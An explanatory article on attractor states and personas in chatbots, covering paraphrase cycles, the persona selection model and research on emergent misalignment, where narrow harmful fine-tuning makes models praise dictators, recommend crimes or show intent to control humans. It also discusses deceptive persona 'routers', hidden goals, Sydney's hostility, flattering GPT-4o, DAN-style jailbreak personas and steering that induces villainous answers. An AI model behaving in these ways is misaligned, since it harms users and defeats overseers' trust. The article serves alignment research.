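# Attractor states in chatbots: persistent personas, how they arise and how developers suppress them

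## What an attractor state in a chatbot is

An attractor state in a chatbot is a recognisable way of behaving that the underlying language model reaches from many starting points and then tends to stay in. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI accidentally over-trained a model to write positive text. Whatever story opening they gave it, the continuation ended at a wedding party. At least once, the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

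OpenAI did not intend its model to end up at weddings. The better-known attractor states in chatbots were also unintended, including the hostile "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing and the mystical talk of Claude models left to converse with each other. Attractor states arise from the way a model produces a conversation.

### How a chatbot produces a conversation

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these steps.

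Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions (*llms roleplay characters*). Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot through example conversations and rewards for good replies. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches the model to write as many personas, meaning characters with traits and a voice, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

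A chatbot conversation is a single text that grows with each message. It opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from the user, and then the user's messages alternate with the model's replies. For every new reply, the software feeds the model the whole text again, up to a limit called the context window (128,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used in several experiments below). The model has no other record of the conversation. Because it predicts each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies, a tone that appears early can affect everything after it.

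### Attractors and basins

Because each reply feeds the next, researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change step by step under a rule. Such a system has a state x, which is everything about it that bears on what happens next, and an update rule F. With input u from outside and an element of chance ε, the rule reads:

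x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), ε(t))

If we ignore input and chance, a fixed point is a state that the rule F leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x. A cycle is a set of states that the system visits in turn. In a two-step cycle, F takes a to b and b back to a. Neither a fixed point nor a cycle has to be an attractor. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl are both at fixed points, but only the one inside the bowl rolls back after a nudge.

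A set of states is an attractor if it meets three conditions. A system inside the set stays inside, a system that starts anywhere in some surrounding region ends up in the set, and no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. One system can have many attractors, and two almost identical starting points can lie in different basins.

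| Term | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| State | The text now in the context window |
| Update rule | The model, the software that draws tokens, and the rule for adding each reply to the text |
| Input | The user's messages and anything else from outside, such as search results |
| Chance | The random draw of each token |
| Fixed point | The same reply, turn after turn |
| Cycle | Two or more replies that alternate |
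| Attractor state | A mode (a recurring pattern such as a persona, a tone or a theme) that draws conversations in and holds them |
| Basin | The starting points from which conversations end up in that mode |

The term "attractor" fits chatbots only loosely. The usual definition, which *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) sets out, concerns systems without external input, but a chatbot receives input from its user at every turn. A chatbot that stays hostile while its user keeps provoking it may not be in an attractor state, because the provocation may be keeping it hostile, much as a finger can hold a marble against the side of a bowl.

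Runs from the same starting point can end in different places, so a starting point belongs to a basin only with some probability, and a usable definition of an attractor has to allow for that. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini in loops of 30 steps, feeding its output back to it, and sorted the final texts into clusters. Two runs from the same prompt, with no interference, ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which deals with chains of reasoning, defines an attractor by the probability that separately sampled runs enter a group of states and the probability that they remain in it. It excludes any group that covers 60% or more of the clusters, because almost every run would enter and stay in a group that large, whatever the model.

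There is also the matter of what counts as the same state. A growing transcript never repeats exactly, so what recurs has to be some feature of the recent text, and the researcher must choose which. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, made the choice explicit. They passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 model calls, each call reworking the output of the one before, and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each feature they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

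final = I + s × initial

An attractor sits where the two values are equal, at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If s is 0, every text ends at the same value wherever it began, whereas the starting text still decides the outcome if s is close to 1. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its values quickly clustered near zero. Instructions to continue a text produced stronger attractors than instructions to rephrase it. Every combination of model, task and feature had an attractor by this measure, but any fitted slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, so the differences in strength are more informative.

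### A two-step cycle in repeated paraphrasing

The strictest known example has no user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had a model paraphrase a human-written text, then paraphrase its own output repeatedly, for 15 rounds in all. Each round follows T(n+1) = P(T(n)), where T(n) is the text after n rounds and P is the model with its paraphrasing instruction. The model receives only the latest version each time, so the whole state is one short text. The main experiment tested eight models on 1,000 English sentences and a smaller Chinese set.

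Over repeated rounds of rephrasing, GPT-4o-mini began to alternate between two wordings, though many others were possible. One sentence described the filibuster in the US Senate as a way to keep 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By round 7, GPT-4o-mini was calling it a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority". In round 8 it used "protection" and "overpowering the minority", and in round 9 it returned to "safeguard" and "dominating".

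To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. They used edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical. The periodicity score is one minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On the English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B, which had a comparatively weak cycle, scored 0.60.

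Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if b is a good paraphrase of a, then a is a good paraphrase of b. With each round, successive versions became easier to predict from each other, until prediction in both directions was nearly certain. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, produced the same pattern, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

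They then tried to break the cycle, but it persisted when they raised the temperature, chose randomly among four differently worded instructions at each round, or rotated among four models. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. Prompting GPT-4o-mini for more varied grammar and syntax lowered its score on longer texts from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. When each new version had to differ from the two before it, the models fell into a three-step cycle.

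Each sentence ends up alternating between its own two wordings, so the texts cycle in the same way without converging on a common text. A chatbot's persona is a looser pattern than this cycle, and it occurs in a system with a user and a much longer memory, so it needs its own tests.

### Three tests

Three tests help distinguish an attractor state from a mode that just happens to occur: whether the mode arises from different starting points, persists after its trigger is gone, and returns after a disturbance.

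Testing for an attractor state requires starting points that differ substantially, because similar openings can produce similar endings on their own. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from February 2026, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts, and each model's end state was roughly consistent across the five. But the prompts were near-synonyms, along the lines of "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and one reader objected that their vaguely hippie tone might have influenced the results. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides firmer evidence. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other, a setup called self-play, on 20 controversial topics. They converted every reply into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. After they subtracted the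 effect of topic, each model's final replies were closer to one another than to those of any other model. Squared distances between models were 1.5 to 4.1 times those within a model. The result held with neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and with new random draws. This shows that a model's conversations end somewhere characteristic, but not that they would return there if someone steered them away.

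Persistence is harder to establish in a chatbot than in a bowl, since the trigger usually stays in the context window. If a user asks for a pirate's voice and the model still talks like a pirate ten turns later, it may simply be following the request, which is still in the text. A stricter test waits until the trigger has dropped out of the text. Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens of foreign text into settled loops and counted those that left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. The share was about 36% when the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters and about half when it kept everything, which suggests that some of what looks like a lasting mode depends on the trigger remaining in the text.

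janus gave an early demonstration of a model returning to an attractor after a disturbance, using text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave a noncommittal answer that ended by leaving the matter to the individual. janus changed words partway through the answer and had the model continue from there. The continuation departed from the original only as long as it had to for the changed words to make sense, then returned to nearly the same closing sentence, in one case word for word. With enough changes the model did not return, and one altered answer concluded that bugs are probably real. janus found no comparable attractors in the base model davinci. These runs used temperature 0, which removes chance from the comparison. At ordinary settings, a researcher also needs undisturbed runs for comparison, because Kaplanski's identical loops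 often diverged on their own.

### One conversation or every conversation

Some modes belong to a single conversation, while others are habits that a model shows in every conversation. For example, when janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, even though nothing earlier in the text suggested that number. Lambert describes a more consequential habit in *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, made the model absurdly flattering.

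In the equation above, whether a conversation is in a mode of its own depends on x, the text so far, so a user can leave the mode by opening a new chat. A habit comes from F, chiefly from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so it is already present in a new chat, and only the developer can do much about it. The persistence test is of little use for a habit, because there is no trigger to remove. The wedding parties resemble both a mode and a habit. Each story took some text to reach its wedding, but training had changed F so much that every opening seemed to lie in a single basin, or at least every opening from the one fiction dataset that Christiano's team tried. janus called this a global attractor, in contrast to text-davinci-002, where dissimilar prompts tended to lead to different attractors.

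### How the word came into use

Researchers who write about language models took the word "attractor" from more than one field. janus took it from dynamical systems in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. A few months later Cleo Nardo, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), conjectured that the rebellious opposites of a chatbot's intended character are attractor states, and cited Bing's Sydney as evidence. In 2024 Perez and colleagues took the word from cultural attraction theory, a line of research dating from the 1980s into why stories and customs drift towards certain stable forms as people pass them on.

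Attractor states in chatbots drew wider attention in 2025, when Anthropic reported a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of its model Claude. Two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, answered questions about it in *Claude Finds God*, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay titled *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. By 2026 people were cataloguing such states model by model, and some researchers had become more careful with the term. Ko and Geiping write of "attractor-like basins", and Kaplanski of "attractor-like regimes".

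## Where the characters come from and how training selects among them

A conversation can settle into a persona only if the model can write that persona. The model learns to write many characters in pretraining, and post-training favours one of them, the Assistant. The others matter for attractor states because a later conversation or round of training may bring them back.

### Why a text predictor learns characters

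People wrote most of the text in a pretraining dataset, and what comes next in a text depends on who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a writer's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict what they write. A model can predict the rest of a text more accurately if it infers these characteristics from the opening, so training on prediction favours models that do.

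Fiction demands the same ability. Marks and colleagues describe a short passage that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he also wants it, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict that reference, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know.

We can write such a prediction as a sum over possible characters:

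p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the text so far, y is a continuation, and c is a character who might be writing it. The first factor is the probability of c given the text, and the second is the probability that c would continue the text with y. The sum describes roughly what a good predictor of human text has to achieve, though nobody builds it into a network.

Changing the prompt changes how much weight each character gets, and this alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. In 2021 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model continued in the same manner. The character was new at the time, and *llms roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training text about the persona it was supposed to play, only text about fictional robots and computers that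 behaved differently. Training data now includes plenty of text about chatbots, and there is some evidence that newer models behave the way that text describes.

### How post-training selects the Assistant

Post-training changes the weights instead of the prompt. According to the persona selection model, the network is still writing a character afterwards.

The theory comes with a rule for predicting what a training example will do. Given a prompt x and an answer y, ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the notation above, this resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

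p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Training on an answer gives more weight to characters who would have given it and less to the others. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) only changes these weights. Post-training also creates a few internal representations that the base model lacks, though these were under 1% of the total in one study they cite.

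The rule explains some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for example that the US had 38 states. Another team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of German replies.

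Assistants also show traces of the characters they were built from. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a secret goal, it filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught this goal. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can identify emotional content from a base model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) as accurately as from those of a post-trained version. Post-training had rearranged the representations of emotion without creating them.

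*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which characters the Assistant borrows from by fine-tuning the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 synthetic stories, half about people who help others kindly and half about people who help dismissively. When told not to do something, the kind helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second run swapped the animals. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the kind helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10% of the time. With a system prompt specifying a dismissive persona, the dismissive helpers' habit became the more common one, so the model had learned both habits and associated each with a type of person.

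This result supports the idea of selection but doesn't fit the rule easily. Someone who writes about bees when asked for a story is a storyteller, but doesn't necessarily talk about bees outside the story. The stories contained only humans, and the Assistant has never been trained to identify as human, which is why *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model. The rule seems to need the addition that traits also spread between characters that resemble each other.

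Marks and colleagues do not claim that the underlying idea is new. janus's essay *Simulators* (2022) treated the language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as what it simulates, so a character's goals need not be the model's own. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as engaged in role play. In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist focused on how little the Assistant's makers had specified about it, which left the model to fill in the character from what it had learned. The 2026 essay by Marks and colleagues added a name for the idea, the rule about training examples and a survey of the evidence.

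### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

If the persona accounts for everything a chatbot does, a developer only has to make sure that the persona is good. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals.

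An intermediate possibility is that the model learns a "router" in post-training, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to write. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a character who lies, or it could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, but the chatbot still deceives its user. Similarly, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to change persona until one holds the user's attention, even if no single persona has that aim. Such a router would itself steer conversations towards particular modes.

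Marks and colleagues looked for signs of preferences in text outside the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip in which heads meant a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it dislikes. When the model was made to finish the user's message, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant was not speaking. The network could have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might simply carry over into other text. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

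The answer may also change as training changes. One reader of Marks and colleagues' work expected heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that the theory could become much less useful.

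### Emergent misalignment as a test

The most closely studied test of the selection rule is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

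Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code but framed the requests as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, the difference had to come from what the answers implied about whoever gave them. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is just being helpful. Developers use this principle in inoculation prompting, which Anthropic's *Persona selection model* compares to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

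A critic in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' essay questioned whether the theory predicted this result or only explained it afterwards. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security, and that supporters of the theory would also have claimed success if the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training data does not look like ordinary carelessness. Each answer fills in a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. The co-author estimated that about a sixth of the answers insert, unprompted, a command that gives every user full access to a file.

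Bayes' rule helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a hundred to one, but that a malicious programmer is 10% more likely to produce each of the training answers. About 50 independent examples would then offset the greater number of careless programmers, since 1.1 to the power of 48 is roughly 100. The dataset has 6,000 examples, so the result would depend far more on which type fits the answers better than on how common each type is. A small difference in the other direction would favor the careless programmer just as decisively. So the critic is right that the outcome was hard to foresee without studying the data, but conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

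Later experiments showed that insecure code is one of many triggers. For the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in each of eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set produced broad misalignment, which they define as showing an intent to harm or control humans, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training were about as susceptible, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training.

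### Finding a "toxic persona" and steering it

If fine-tuning brings out an existing character, that character should be visible inside the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder. At each layer of a language model, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few building blocks from a very large stock:

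h ≈ b + Σ aᵢ × dᵢ

Here h is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and aᵢ measures how active that feature is. Training pushes almost all of the aᵢ to zero, so only a few features describe any one token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is most active.

The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then compared the activity of each feature before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features most worth testing. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

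h′ = h + α × d

They limited the strength α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Adding any of ten features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting them made fine-tuned models less misaligned.

The strongest of the ten features was number 10, the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. GPT-4o steered with this feature answered like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The increase in feature 10 alone separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Feature 10 also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on misalignment at that level.

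Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN", the "do anything now" jailbreak character. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. Because so little information was enough, the OpenAI team suggests that training drew on a representation already in the model.

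In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. The fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal and for identifying as an assistant. When they steered aligned versions of the models, a single feature in Gemma 3 27B that normally activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning.

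Only about a fifth of the candidate features that Vetter and colleagues had picked by hand could induce misalignment, and features drawn at random from the same pool of most-shifted features almost never did, with average rates of 0.2% or less. The effective features produced different kinds of misaligned behaviour, so "misaligned persona" is a label for a family of characters. One feature made Gemma 2 produce megalomaniacal declarations, and another made it moralise about gender roles.

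### Whether the characters were there before

All of these features came from comparisons that involved a misaligned model, so a sceptic could object that the researchers looked for villainous characters after the fact. Nadaf answers this objection by fixing the structure in advance, using the released model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf used these differences to compute a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space for each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008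 for random subspaces, so the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject. About 82% of the shared structure lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf then removed this structure from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. If U holds the directions of the subspace, the operation is:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

When Nadaf removed the structure, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the structure to the original model, which had never been fine-tuned on bad data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the dose increased, while adding a random direction of equal size had no effect.

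This is strong evidence that a harmful persona was available before the harmful training. But Nadaf used a model that had already been through post-training, so the structure may not date from pretraining. Removing that structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to write any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment.

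Nadaf's results also weaken the evidence from the security-course control. In the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational framing did; the difference was about 7% of the push they had in common. After 375 steps, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the one trained with the educational framing 4.5% to 8.0%. If anything, this reverses the order that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Their control may therefore not carry over to every model, though results from a single model of moderate size, with such low rates, do not overturn it.

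Vetter and colleagues looked for the characters' origins in training text. They could not inspect the data behind their four models, so they ranked a million web documents from an open pretraining collection by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts. The features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any topic.

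If such documents had created the villains, training on them might bring the villains out. Vetter and colleagues rewrote each document as an answer to a question, kept the human author's content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on up to 1,000 of these pairs. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. These synthetic pairs raised the rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3. The rate reached 10.8% in Gemma 2 when the pairs came from documents chosen with Gemma 3's feature. Fewer than 10% of the answers were incoherent in either case. Synthetic pairs based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same settings, so the content of the chosen documents also contributed.

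The selection rule may explain the difference. Someone who answers a question with a fan-site description of a villain is most likely a fan. In the synthetic pairs, the Assistant may be speaking as the villain, and Vetter and colleagues suggest that such data ties an existing persona to the assistant role. *Story Imprinting* also supports this explanation, since its Assistant adopted little from characters unlike itself. But the synthetic answers were written by a language model rather than by people, and Vetter and colleagues cannot say whether the format or the phrasing mattered more.

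### Repair and removal

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse by further training. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had reversed the broad change in character more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code.

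Such a quick repair makes sense if training only changes how likely each character is to appear. It also suggests that the toxic persona is still in the repaired model, though it rarely appears. Steering could bring out that persona in the original GPT-4o, which had never been trained on insecure code, so returning a model to its original state would not remove it.

Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of already misaligned models to remove the persona structure, and none worked. The first was meant to separate the harmful disposition from the ability to depict a bad author, but it reduced the ability more than the disposition. The second subtracted the persona component from fine-tuning's changes to the weights. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

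The third edit removed the subspace from the weights that write into the model's activations. To check whether the disposition was gone or hidden, Nadaf injected the persona direction in increasing doses. A model that had lost the disposition should need a larger dose before it favours misaligned answers, but the edited model needed the same dose as before. When Nadaf extracted the structure again, about 97% of it lay inside the removed subspace.

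All three edits used the same method to translate directions in the activations into directions in the weights, and a better translation might succeed. Nadaf also found that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions, which nobody has yet tried to edit after training. Removing the structure from the activations while the fine-tuned model generated text worked better than the weight edits, but it eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

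### The rival account: personas that blur together

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If the training only made the Assistant more like a villain, the model should still play other characters, such as a tour guide, as it did before.

To test this, they fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each version then answered 30 questions about moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the role of 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. It answered every question ten times in each role, for a total of 30,000 answers per version.

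After fine-tuning, the answers moved toward the extremes of the 0-to-5 scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. GPT-4o answered each of the 3,000 combinations of person and question ten times, and its answers spanned at least four points for 109 combinations after insecure code, 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. A loss of general ability did not explain the change, since none of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors in 300 attempts at a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

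Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 different roles. They measured how many directions the variation between roles occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread evenly over n directions, the ratio is n. Shifting every role equally towards a villain would not change the ratio. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two drops was only half a percentage point. Each version came from a single training run.

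Much of the damage also occurs without harmful data. A measure of how consistently the models answered fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Fine-tuning on thousands of programs seems to disturb the personas even when the code is secure, and to disturb them more when it is insecure.

The steering experiments support selection. Adding one direction to an undamaged model produces coherent villains, and does so more often than fine-tuning in Gemma 3 and in Nadaf's Qwen model, so misalignment does not require damage to the model. The quick repair also fits selection better, since 120 examples seem too few to rebuild a lost ability to tell characters apart. Blurring also does not easily explain why the answers become malicious rather than just erratic. Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's concepts of "assistant" and "helpful"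 become mixed with concepts of misbehaviour, but they have not tested this directly.

The questionnaire results favour blurring, because a change confined to the Assistant should not affect the tour guide. A comparison with deliberately toxic characters also favours blurring. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play such characters, the models' scores for care and fairness dropped. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept those scores high and rated nearly everything else high too. If fine-tuning had simply selected one of the toxic characters, the scores should have matched.

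The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, and together they explain the results better than either does alone. Selection explains the content of the misaligned answers, and blurring explains the disturbance in every other role. To distinguish the two accounts, Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in every role. If the Assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct and stable, selection would be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

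## How a conversation settles into a mode and stays there

Fine-tuning changes how likely a chatbot is to play each character at the start of a conversation. During the conversation, the weights stay fixed and only the text changes, but the chatbot can still end up playing a very different character from the one it started with.

### A reply as evidence about the speaker

Bayes' rule, which describes roughly how a training example shifts weight between characters, also applies to the replies a chatbot has already given in a conversation. For two possible characters, c₁ and c₂, the rule is simplest in odds form:

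p(c₁ | x, y) / p(c₂ | x, y) = [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)] × [p(y | x, c₁) / p(y | x, c₂)]

After the latest reply, the odds of the first character over the second equal the previous odds multiplied by how many times likelier the first was than the second to write that reply, given the text so far.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 1 to 9 that the speaker is hostile rather than friendly, and that a hostile speaker is 30 times as likely to make a certain cutting remark. If the software happens to draw that remark, the odds become 30 to 9, and the probability that the speaker is hostile rises from 10% to 77%. The remark may have been an unlucky draw, but nothing in the transcript marks it as one. In a process called self-conditioning, the next reply is then likely to be hostile too, which raises the odds again.

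The user's messages count as evidence in the same way. A complaint about the chatbot's rudeness makes it more probable that the speaker is hostile, since people complain more often to hostile speakers than to friendly ones. Real networks only approximate this calculation, but it gives a baseline for judging claims about where conversations end up.

### The Waluigi conjecture

Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that self-conditioning favours rebels over loyal assistants. Nardo named the loyal character Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. In the post's example, a prompt shows a chatbot named Bob agreeing that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats only a full English breakfast. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob is lying and secretly loves croissants, so a good predictor has to allow for that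 possibility.

Nardo gave several reasons why describing a character also makes its opposite more likely. Rules tend to appear in texts where people break them, so a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had such discussions. Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse traits. And specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but flipping them takes very little.

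The conjecture rests on an asymmetry between the two characters. Waluigi can say anything Luigi would, because he may be pretending, but Luigi would never say he loves croissants. A loyal reply is therefore weak evidence for Luigi, while a single rebellious line rules him out for good. Nardo concluded that the longer a conversation runs, the more certain it is to collapse into a Waluigi, and that the reverse change should not happen.

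Readers objected that a small chance at every step does not add up to certainty if the chance keeps shrinking. One of them gave an example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the two characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in Luigi's favour, because Luigi is twice as likely as Waluigi to say it.

| A's so far | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next symbol is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
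|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 9/16 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 1025/2048 |

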